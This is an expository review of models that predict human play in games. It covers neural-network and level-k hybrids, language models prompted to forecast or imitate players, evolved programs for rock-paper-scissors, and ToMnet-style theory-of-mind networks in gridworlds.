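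The preprint's supplement gives Nash equilibrium a completeness of 24%, but the researchers based that score only on $R^2$, while the other models' scores average $R^2$ and squared error. In this case $R^2$ reflects how well forecasts rise and fall with the observed shares, even when the forecasts are far too extreme. Nash equilibrium's squared error is 0.1625, almost twice the 0.0875 of random guessing, so its completeness by that measure alone would be negative.

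A model scores 100% if it predicts as well as the plain network. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that any algorithm may fall short of the best possible prediction, which would make models measured against it look more complete than they are. With only 39 choices on each side of a table, the observed shares differ from the true ones by chance. The preprint's figures imply that this alone contributes about 0.0043 to the squared error, and the plain network's error is 0.0073. Measured against that lower limit, the network would be about 96% complete, the best hybrid 94% and the level-1 model 79%. The network is therefore a good benchmark for these games, and using it overstates the other models' completeness by only about three percentage points.

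### How much the theory contributes

The hybrids' high scores are harder to interpret. In the example above, B earns 10.1 more than A in expectation. If 55% of people chose B, a precision of 0.02 would reproduce that, and if 90% did, a precision of 0.22 would. The right precision can fit any share above one half exactly. The classical part of the model therefore determines only which action is more popular, while the network sets how much more popular it is. When the opponent's precision can vary too, the network may also affect which action is more popular, though not in this game, because B is better against every belief the model allows.

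The networks compute the precision for a held-out game from its payoffs, without data on how people played it, so a score of 96% shows that the strength of people's preferences is predictable. But the regularity may have nothing to do with noise. For example, people might dislike unequal outcomes, which the model's utility function leaves out. Fewer people would then choose the action with the higher expected payoff in games where it also leads to inequality, and training would lower the precision to match. A consistent preference would then appear in the model as difficulty in working out the best response.

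The parameters do show some sign of absorbing other errors. In the level-2 hybrid, players have an average precision of 9.28 but attribute an average of only 1.09 to their opponents. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar gap in their quantal level-k model and suspected that it compensated for the assumption that level-2 players ignore level-0 opponents. The level-2 hybrid makes the same assumption.

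Zhu and colleagues conclude that the game affects people's ability to respond well more than their ability to predict others. They base this on hybrids in which only one precision varies. Varying the player's own precision gives 94% in the preprint, and varying the opponent's gives 74%, but fixing both gives 86%. A network that can vary a parameter can also hold it constant, so the 74% suggests that the training went wrong or the network overfitted. That score is therefore weak evidence that people's beliefs about opponents hardly change from game to game.

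Liang recommends also measuring restrictiveness in cases like this, because a model can be complete either by capturing the right regularities or by being able to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure restrictiveness by fitting a model to artificial data and seeing how badly it does. A score of 0 means that the model can reproduce any pattern, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a naive rule. Level-1($\alpha$) scores 0.91 in Fudenberg and Liang's survey, so its good predictions are not just a result of flexibility. The same test would show how much the level-k equations rule out once networks supply their parameters.

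### An index of complexity

Zhu and colleagues interpret the variation in precision as a response to complexity, the difficulty of forming a belief about the opponent and finding the best response to that belief. To measure complexity without a network, they predicted the level-2 hybrid's precisions from 18 features of the payoff table. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops features that add little, and it kept seven. A feature with a positive weight goes with lower precision, and therefore a higher complexity score.

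| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's | 0.85 |
| Some equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's own payoffs | 0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning needed to settle on an action | 0.38 |
| Player's highest possible payoff | 0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | 0.28 |
| Asymmetry between the players' payoffs | −0.09 |

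Excess dissimilarity measures how much a player has to trade off. It is the gap between her two actions' payoffs, averaged over the columns, minus the gap between the actions' average payoffs. In the example game, A's payoff is 17 lower than B's in one column and 15 higher in the other, so the average gap is 16. The actions' average payoffs are 23.5 and 24.5, a gap of 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 15. The measure is zero when one action is at least as good as the other in both columns.

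Excess dissimilarity and the number of reasoning steps fit the idea of difficulty well, but other parts of the index fit it less naturally. The researchers had expected a high maximum payoff to make a game easier, but its weight has the opposite sign. Three of the features (the player's highest payoff, its lead over the opponent's, and the variance of her payoffs) increase when all her payoffs are scaled up. If people respond to relative differences in payoff, a model that uses absolute differences will need a lower precision when payoffs are large. The index may therefore partly measure the size of the payoffs.

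The large negative weight also has two possible explanations. A game may be easier when one equilibrium is best for everybody, or people may be drawn to such an outcome, as they were in Fudenberg and Liang's hard games. The index captures only part of what the network does, since the features explain 33% of the variation in players' own precision and 2% of the variation in the precision they attribute to opponents.

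Measures other than choices give better evidence for the complexity interpretation. People took longer over games with a higher index (correlation 0.21). In April 2024, Zhu and colleagues ran a preregistered follow-up experiment with 500 newly generated games and 1,008 new people, who also stated after each choice how certain they were that it was their best decision. The index correlated with both response time (0.23) and stated uncertainty (0.24). As in the main experiment, choices depended less on the difference in expected payoff in games with a high index.

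These results are hard to explain if the index only reflects fairness or the size of payoffs, since neither obviously makes people slower and less certain. But the correlations are weak. Each corresponds to only about 4% to 6% of the variation between games, so the index doesn't explain most of what makes people hesitate.

The follow-up also served as a second test of the models. The most flexible hybrid, trained only on the main experiment, predicted the new games with a squared error of 0.0081, compared with 0.0203 for level-1 with fixed noise and risk aversion. But the new games came from the same generator, in similar proportions, and the new participants came from the same website. The games were again all two-by-two, with a pure equilibrium and payoffs between 1 and 50 cents.

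## Language models that imitate players or write models of them

The networks described so far take a game as a table of payoffs, and the one that Zhu and colleagues trained accepts only two-by-two tables. A language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can take the same written instructions as a human participant. Researchers use language models to predict play in three ways. The simplest is to have the model play and treat its choices as a forecast of people's choices. Researchers can also give the model a theory of how people reason before it plays, or have it write short programs that model human play, which they then test on data. Models that simply play have forecast people's choices poorly, and the other two uses do better.

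### The 11–20 game

In 2012 the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game that makes steps of reasoning easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on, so each step down is one more level in a level-k model.

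In equilibrium, players randomise. Asking for 20 always earns 20. For 19 to earn as much on average, the expected bonus must be one shekel, so the opponent must ask for 20 with probability 5%. For 18, the expected bonus must be two shekels, so the opponent must ask for 19 with probability 10%. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Asking for 14 would then earn only 19 on average, so nobody goes lower.

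Arad and Rubinstein also tested two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays the same 17, plus any bonus. The table gives percentages.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, basic and cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
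| 108 people, basic | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 72 people, cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| 53 people, costless | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

The cycle version has the same equilibrium as the basic game, but the most common request moved from 17 to 19.

### Giving the model a theory

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the basic game 1,000 times with no instructions beyond the rules. It asked for 19 in 87% of the runs, compared with 12% of people. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average negative log-likelihood per person minus the lowest value any forecast could reach:

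$$D = \sum_a \bar p_a \log \frac{\bar p_a}{f_a}$$

GPT-4o scored 2.7. With natural logarithms, this means that it gave people's choices a probability about 15 times too low, on geometric average.

They then wrote ten prompts, most of which describe a level of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." GPT-4o played 100 times under each prompt, writing out how others might respond before choosing. The researchers averaged the ten resulting distributions of requests, using the weights that brought the average closest to the human data. The prompt quoted above got 47% of the weight, and one for levels 0 to 5 got 34%. Another 11% went to a prompt to pick low numbers at random "because you think that's the best way to win". This prompt is not really level-k, and its hint is only useful in games that reward low numbers. The mixture reduced the divergence to 0.3.

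Ten adjustable weights make it easy to fit ten percentages well. To show this, the researchers also tried ten prompts that each told the model to always pick one particular number. This set fitted the basic game perfectly but forecast the cycle and costless versions worse than the unprompted model did. Two other sets barely improved the fit even on the basic game. One told the model to act as a historical figure, and its best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar. The other told the model to act as a Myers–Briggs personality type.

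The level-k prompts passed this test, as their weights remained useful when the rules changed. With the weights fixed, the divergence was 0.15 on the costless version and 0.28 on the cycle version, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for the unprompted model.

### Forecasting games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton next wrote four new games. Three adapt the earlier versions to numbers from 1 to 10, and one uses 1 to 7. They preregistered their plan and recorded GPT-4o's choices before 955 people on Prolific played. The level-k prompts reduced the divergence by 53% to 73% relative to the unprompted model. In two of the games, the prompts predicted the new participants' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data did. The new participants played differently from the original students. Their choices in the basic 1–10 game peaked at 8, while the students' choices would correspond to a peak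 at 7.

Four games are too few to show how general this is, so the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, and the size and rule of the bonus. For example, some rules reward both players for choosing the same number, and others reward only the player with the higher number. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random, and after exclusions had 4,249 people in 1,490 of them. With an average of about three people per game, each game gives only a rough estimate of the difference between two forecasts. But the aim was to estimate the average difference over the whole family, and the errors largely cancel out over so many games.

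To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers mixed 20% random play into every model's forecasts except those of cognitive hierarchy, which already includes random level-0 players. Their likelihood ratios imply the following averages, relative to random guessing.

| Forecast | Probability given to people's choices, relative to random guessing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with level-k prompts | 1.22 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.89 |
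| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o without prompts | 0.79 |

The prompted model beat the unprompted one by a factor of 1.54, cognitive hierarchy by 1.48 and equilibrium by 1.38. But the three it beat all did worse than random guessing, so they were not hard to beat.

They do poorly partly because they are overconfident. In a game with 12 options, a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, mixed with 20% random play, has to predict about 41% of people's choices correctly just to match random guessing. If researchers fitted the amount of random play to the data, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did, the same forecast would beat random guessing whenever more than one person in 12 chose that number. Manning and Horton also tried 5%, 10% and 30% random play, and the prompted model stayed ahead.

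The cognitive hierarchy forecast has a similar problem. It assumes an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, which makes only 22% of players level-0. Wright and Leyton-Brown's lower estimate of the average implies more than twice that share. Manning and Horton had no data from these games to set the parameter, and they acknowledge that another value might do better. They added this comparison after posting the paper, so it was not part of the registered plan. They also did not test the stronger quantal cognitive hierarchy model.

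The gain over random guessing does not depend on these choices of benchmark. People chose the prompted model's most likely number 24% of the time, compared with about 9% by chance, and one of its top three 53% of the time. The model therefore has real but modest skill at predicting play in unfamiliar games.

### Inferring a person's type

The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describe individual players, whereas the level-k prompts describe a population. A type vector rates a player from 1 to 5 on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. GPT-4.1 receives the ratings in words, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and then plays as that type. With all five traits there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ types. The researchers recorded ten choices by each type in ten roles from classic games, including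 dividing money, contributing to a public good and the guessing game.

The human data came from MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, where 1,734 people had played at least five of the roles. To predict a person's choice in one game, the researchers find the type that best matches her choices in the others and take the median of that type's ten choices in the held-out game. If she gave a lot away in one game, her best match may be a type with high altruism, and the researchers use that type's choices to predict how much she will return to someone who invests money with her.

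The benchmark was gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees also predict a person's choice from her other games, but they have the advantage of training on how other people played the held-out game. The type vectors' average error was 1.11 times that of the trees, compared with 1.43 times for guessing the choice of a randomly drawn person and 1.73 times for guessing a random number. Across the ten roles, the type vectors' error ranged from 0.94 to 1.24 times that of the trees.

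These figures are slightly optimistic, because for each game they use the number of traits that turned out to predict it best. They also leave out a simple benchmark, predicting the median human choice for everyone. If choices followed a bell curve, the median's error would be about 71% of the error of a random person's choice, or 1.01 on this scale. The trees may therefore gain little from knowing a person's other choices. A type vector could come close to the trees' accuracy by predicting typical play, without capturing much about the individual.

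The trait names may also be misleading. Besides economic traits, Jackson and colleagues tried made-up ones, such as fondness for the smell of old books. Even a single made-up trait improved the fit to people's choices, because changing its rating changed how the model played. With two or more traits, the economic ones fitted best, but the researchers warn that a good fit does not show that these traits are people's actual motives.

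### Programs that reproduce repeated play

Research on predicting repeated play with neural networks began with *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019). The paper used 12 two-by-two games that people had played for 200 rounds each, and predicted play in each game with a network trained on the other 11. The best network, given the previous 20 rounds, predicted the next action correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for the rule that people repeat their last action. Adding the payoffs as input improved predictions when the network was given only a few rounds, but not when it was given more than 11. People's recent moves apparently contained all the information the network could use, though it was not clear from the network's weights what that information was.

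In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for a readable model instead. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots, all of which had patterns that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers then had four language models play the same bots under matching conditions: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B.

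To find a program that reproduces each player's moves, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code by repeatedly modifying it and selecting the better versions. It starts from a short program that gives each move a probability of one third. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives some earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change. The system fits the new program's parameters to the data and scores it on how well it predicts held-out play and how simple its code is. Programs that score well become starting points for further changes. The researchers then picked the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best.

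The best evolved programs and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, predicted people's play about equally well. The programs predicted three of the four language models better than the network did, and they predicted people and all four language models better than a classical learning model did.

The program for people has two main parts. The first is a table that gives each of the player's three moves a value after each possible outcome of the previous round. The program updates these values from the points won. The second part counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The program uses the counts to predict the opponent's next move and the table to choose a reply, with some tendency to repeat its last move. The Gemini programs have the same parts, but they count what the opponent plays after each of three possible previous moves. GPT-5.1's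 program keeps a larger table of 27 counts.

The difference matters against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting how often it plays each one doesn't help predict its next move, but counting which move follows which is enough to predict it every time. The human program can still learn to beat this bot through its table of values, but only by trying moves and seeing what they earn. This fits the results, in which both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 reached a high win rate sooner than people did, though people eventually won about as often against the bots they could beat. The three models also exploited two complex bots against which people did little better than chance.

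Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how players choose, because many programs of different complexity predicted almost equally well. Most of the programs that predicted people and Gemini 2.5 Pro well model the opponent in some way, so the evidence for opponent modeling is stronger than the evidence for an exact table size. The program fitted to people describes their average play. If some people noticed the bots' patterns and others did not, a single program with simple counts could fit the group without describing either kind of person.

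### How the models' own play differs from people's

A year earlier, language models had seemed less adaptable than people. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, against two rule-based bots in rock-paper-scissors. Over 50 rounds, people beat the first bot by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 but lost to the second by 6.4, and they hardly changed how they played from one bot to the other. The bots and payoffs differ from those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the newer models' success did not make them better stand-ins for people, because they now adapt more than people do.

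Zheng and colleagues also compared cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Some players knew that there would be exactly one round. Others heard that the game would continue after each round with a probability of zero, which amounts to the same thing. People cooperated 10% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, while the models cooperated 16% and 33% of the time. The mere mention of continuing seems to have made the models cooperate more. With a 75% chance of another round, the models' average of 37.8% was almost the same as people's 37.6%. However, that average included 98.7% for Claude 3.5 and 0.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so an average over models can be close to the human rate even when most of the models are not.

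*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compares four open-weight models with existing human data on 144 two-by-two games. Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 chose the action that theory recommends less often as games grew more complex, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.42, compared with −0.44 for people. But these models responded about twice as strongly as people to differences in payoff, and they coordinated in only 17–33% of pairings, compared with 47–53% for people. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, coordinated about as well as people but followed the theory much more closely in complex games.

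Ferraz and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity. The two versions of Qwen2.5, before and after training to follow instructions, made almost the same choices. The activity of both contained a signal for how strongly the payoffs favoured the recommended action. This signal helped predict the choice, after accounting for the payoffs themselves, only in the instruction-trained version. Two models can therefore make the same choices through different internal processes, and a match with people's choices is no evidence that a model reasons as they do.

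### Published experiments in the training text

The training data of language models probably covers many of the experiments that researchers test them on. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that in well-known games the models retrieve the published solution instead of reasoning within human limits. In his review of 15 comparisons, which relies largely on abstracts, models were more generous, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Retrieval could explain why models choose very low numbers in the guessing game. It explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma less well, because the textbook solution is to defect. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o tends to choose 19 in the 11–20 game, since that is not the equilibrium.

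The greater worry for forecasting is that a model's training data may include the human results. GPT-4o may have been trained on Arad and Rubinstein's paper, which reports all three versions of their game. Its unprompted play shows no sign of this, but prompts about levels of thinking use that literature's terms and could lead the model to reproduce the results. The researchers who wrote the prompts also knew that Arad and Rubinstein had explained the data with levels 0 to 3 and some random choice. The good scores on the cycle and costless versions are therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability on their own.

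Manning and Horton collected new data because, they argue, nobody can rule out such leaks for existing data. The 1–10 games closely resemble the original, so memory could still help the model there. But in two of them the prompted model predicted people better than the original data did, which it could not have done simply by recalling that data. Almost none of the 883,320 generated games can have appeared in any training text, so the gain of 1.22 over random guessing is the result that leaks are least likely to explain.

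Jackson and colleagues used classic games and do not claim that these were absent from GPT-4.1's training text. That text is unlikely to include an individual student's choices, but it could easily include descriptions of how people usually play the dictator game. Such descriptions would improve the model's forecasts of typical play, which may account for much of the type vectors' accuracy.

Evolved programs are less exposed to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash may well have drawn on published work on rock-paper-scissors when it wrote them, but a finished program is a short piece of code with fitted parameters. It has no access to Gemini's training text, and it still has to predict moves that were not used to fit it.

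## ToMnet: a network that learns to predict unfamiliar agents in gridworlds

Most of the models so far predict how a whole population plays, but Jackson and colleagues' type vectors predicted one person's choice from her choices in other games. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues had already given a neural network a similar task in gridworlds in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They called the network ToMnet, after theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet receives recordings of a few episodes of an agent that was not in its training data and predicts what that agent will do on a new map. It predicted new agents almost as well as familiar ones when both came from the same population. Similar networks often did badly when later researchers changed the maps or the order of training.

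### Learning to learn about agents

Each map is an 11 by 11 grid with random walls and four coloured objects. On every turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and the episode ends when it reaches an object or runs out of time. ToMnet's input includes the whole map and every recorded move, but not the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

For each training example, a program picks an agent, records its behaviour on some maps and then places it on a new one. ToMnet predicts what the agent will do there, and training adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to what the agent did. The next example usually involves a different agent, so storing one agent's habits in the weights would be little use. Training therefore favours weights that let the network infer any agent's habits from its past episodes. This is called meta-learning, or learning to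 learn.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the trained network in Bayesian terms. Its weights act as a prior because they contain what the agents in the training population have in common. ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding acts as a posterior, which is the prior updated with evidence about that agent. If there are no past episodes, ToMnet forecasts from the prior alone. The weights stay fixed after training, so a new agent changes only the embedding.

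### The three parts

The character net turns each past episode $\tau_j$ into a list of numbers and adds the lists together:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and $N_{\text{past}}$ is the number of past episodes. The embedding has only two or eight numbers, so it has to be a very brief summary of the agent.

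The mental state net does the same for the current episode, using everything up to the previous move as well as the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{\text{current},\,0:t-1},\; e_{\text{char}})$$

This part matters only for agents with a memory or a changing plan, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left it out of the simpler experiments. The prediction net then combines both embeddings with the current map $x_t$ to give a probability for each action:

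$$\hat\pi(a \mid x_t,\, e_{\text{char}},\, e_{\text{mental}})$$

In most experiments, ToMnet also predicts which object the agent will end up taking and where the agent will spend its time. The second prediction is the successor representation, which gives each square a share of the agent's future visits and counts later visits for less. For example, if an agent has three squares left to visit, including its current one, and each step halves the weight, the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. Training minimises an equally weighted sum of the negative log-likelihoods for the action and the objects and a similar score for the visits. Except in the first experiment, training used 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in all.

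### Random agents and the cross-population test

The first agents ignored the map and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how varied an agent's moves are. With $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly every agent repeats one action, while with $\alpha = 3$, most agents use all five. The researchers called the agents drawn with the same $\alpha$ a species and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species.

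These agents are useful because the best possible forecast is known exactly. After $N$ observed moves, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}$$

Suppose an agent's only recorded move is to the left. The chance that it goes left again is $1.01/1.05$, or 96%, if it belongs to the near-deterministic species, and $4/16$, or 25%, if it belongs to the erratic species. If the agent has instead made five recorded moves, all to the left, these chances rise to 99% and 40%. ToMnet learned to predict probabilities close to the exact ones without being given the formula.

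Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each network on the other species, giving it one past move per agent. Each network predicted best on the species it was trained on. We can use the formula to calculate how much the wrong prior worsens predictions. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (with natural logarithms) of an ideal Bayesian forecaster after one move.

| Prior suited to | Near-deterministic agents | Erratic agents |
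|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic agents | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| Erratic agents | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| Random guessing | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Predictions are worst when a forecaster that assumes consistent behavior faces erratic agents. It assigns a 96% probability to a repeat that happens only a quarter of the time, and does far worse than random guessing. The opposite mistake is less harmful, because a forecaster that assumes erratic behavior never makes very confident predictions.

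They also trained a ToMnet on a mixture of the two species and gave it five past moves. It learned to infer which species an agent probably belonged to and adjusted its forecasts to match. A single move doesn't help identify the species, because an agent of either kind is equally likely to start in any direction. But if all five moves go left, the near-deterministic species is about 100 times as likely as the other, and the best forecast is a 99% chance of another left. If two go left and the other three are all different, the agent is almost certainly erratic, and the best forecast is a 25% chance of left.

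So a network can predict agents from more than one population if it was trained on all of them. But the paper reports this cross-population test only for these agents, which are the simplest it studies.

### Agents with goals

The next agents used value iteration to find the best policy for their own rewards, then followed it. Each agent strongly preferred one of the four objects, and lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. When ToMnet was given one full past episode of an agent, its predictions of the agent's next move, final object and route on a new map broadly matched the agent's behaviour.

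In a harder version, ToMnet received only one move from each of up to ten past maps. Its predictions improved with more moves, but were better than chance even with none. It had learned, for example, that agents leave corners, and that an agent walled in with one object will take it to avoid further penalties. Agents that preferred the same object had similar embeddings, even though ToMnet never received the rewards.

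Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave 20% of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per move. Two moves cancelled out the reward from even the most valuable possible object, so these agents generally took whatever was closest. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere on the new map. If it had taken the green object when that was nearest, it might have preferred green or had the high move penalty. These explanations were about equally likely, because ordinary agents that preferred the nearest of the four objects also made up about 20% of all agents (a quarter of 80%). ToMnet therefore gave green a lower probability than it had given orange, and mostly predicted that the agent would take something nearby.

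### Agents with limited sight or memory

The third group were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to get reward. They got the most reward by visiting a subgoal first and then taking a preferred object. One species was blind but had a memory, one could see a window of 5 by 5 squares but had no memory, and one had both. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120.

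The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the next move, with and without the two embedding nets. The last column converts the score for new agents into the geometric mean of the probabilities that ToMnet gave to their actual moves.

| Parts in use | Familiar agents | New agents | Probability of new agents' moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 1.12 | 33% |
| Character net | 0.84 | 0.86 | 42% |
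| Mental state net | 0.83 | 0.98 | 38% |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 48% |

Without either net, ToMnet is close to behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the actions recorded in each situation. Giving ToMnet the agent's history raised the average probability it assigned to the agent's actual action from 33% to 48%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The full network did almost as well on new agents as on familiar ones. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so that ToMnet used one agent's history to predict another's actions, its score rose to 2.02 (lower is better), worse than random guessing.

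The 120 new agents came from only 30 trained networks, ten of each species. The researchers made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects. The networks had the same designs and training as the familiar agents and differed only in their random seeds. The result is good evidence that ToMnet can predict new members of a known population, but it doesn't show that ToMnet can predict new kinds of agent.

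When Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty that forced the embeddings to be simpler, the agents with sight but no memory split into two clusters. One cluster explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise, a difference the researchers had not known about.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs says that Sally will look in the basket.

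Rabinowitz and colleagues built a gridworld version. Whenever an agent reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. An agent with a 5-by-5 field of view could see changes only within two squares of itself. If its preferred object was farther away than that when the swap happened, the agent still headed to where it had last seen the object. ToMnet's input included the swap whether or not the agent saw it, so ToMnet had to ignore information the agent lacked in order to predict its behavior correctly.

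On routes designed for the test, ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would be much less likely to turn back after a swap they could see, and would carry on as before after one they couldn't. On ordinary maps its predictions were less sharp, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern was much the same when its training data contained no swaps, so ToMnet can't have just memorised how agents react to them. It may have learned that an agent's next move depends on the objects near it now and those it passed earlier. That rule is enough to pass the test in this gridworld, whether or not we call it an understanding of belief.

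In the last experiment, the agents also reported where they believed each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' moves. Training it this way requires many reported beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to the real world in this form.

None of these experiments tested predictions of human play. Every agent was artificial and acted alone, so none had to respond to another as players in a game do. The training and test maps came from the same generator, and ToMnet could always see the whole map. The experiments after those on random agents compared ToMnet only with reduced versions of itself, so the paper does not show whether another kind of model would have done better.

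### New maps and new mixtures

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks modelled on ToMnet on maps that differed from the training maps. Some training episodes showed an agent crossing the map to a single object. Others showed an agent consistently choosing one of two objects right beside it. In the test, an agent chose the same one of two distant objects eight times, and then the objects swapped places. A network passed if its predictions matched the agent following the object more closely than the agent returning to the old location.

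Guessing would score 50%, and the three networks scored 48%, 48% and 26%. The first two predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. The third had learned a preference for the location instead of the object. All three were almost perfect at recognising efficient routes, so they had learned how agents move. They had also seen consistent preferences in training, but could not combine the two on a new map.

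*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of animated 3D scenes, reports a similar result. It tested an extended ToMnet on pairs of videos, one of which showed behaviour that did not fit what the agent had done before. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigned a higher surprise value to that video.

| | All types of scene in training | One type held out | One whole scenario held out |
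|---|---|---|---|
| Extended ToMnet | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| Bayesian planning model | 96% | 94% | 94% |

One human rater scored 91%. The extended ToMnet got only 5% of the pairs right on one held-out type, in which the surprising video showed an agent passing through a wall. It scored high on familiar types partly because of shortcuts. In some of these types, the agent always moved away from the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's choice without using the agent's past behaviour.

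The comparison favours the planning model, which has a physics simulator and the assumption of efficient planning built in. The extended ToMnet had to learn both from 1,920 training trials, far fewer than the original's 32 million examples. More varied training might narrow the gap, but the scores show that a network of this kind depends heavily on having seen similar scenes.

ToMnet's accuracy also depends on whether it is trained on different kinds of agent together or one after another. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trained ToMnet on 32 types of agent that had to find a key and then a door. Half of the types searched at random and half searched systematically, and within each half they differed in preferred colour and field of view. When all types were mixed, ToMnet was 88% accurate at identifying whether a random searcher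 was looking for something, walking to it or picking it up. When the types came in sequence, accuracy fell to 53% if the random searchers came last and 37% if they came first.

Forgetting explains only part of this, because accuracy for systematic searchers fell from 76% to 47% even when they were the most recent group in training. Nguyen and colleagues' own design, in which an agent's history sets some of the prediction net's weights, did better in every condition but also lost accuracy when trained on the groups in sequence (from 91% to 56% and 47% for random searchers). A network that has to learn about people as it encounters them would also be trained in sequence.

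One of several critiques of this line of work, *Mind the gap* (2022), argues that the tasks are so narrow that networks can solve them by shortcuts. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin reach a similar conclusion in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They rebuilt ToMnet without the mental state net and trained it on more varied maps. Their version predicted routes accurately, including in a false-belief test, but they attribute this to pattern recognition, since about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. That explanation fits less well with the original ToMnet, which showed the same result without any swaps in training. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's short paper gives no scores that would separate pattern recognition from an understanding of false beliefs.

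### From artificial agents to people

Later versions of ToMnet still mostly model artificial agents. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, with a network that predicts each teammate's next action and priorities. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a related network in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to predict intentions such as picking up an onion. The network learns from correct labels supplied by the game environment. ToMnet+ used data on real people's social networks, but *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the movements themselves as simulated.

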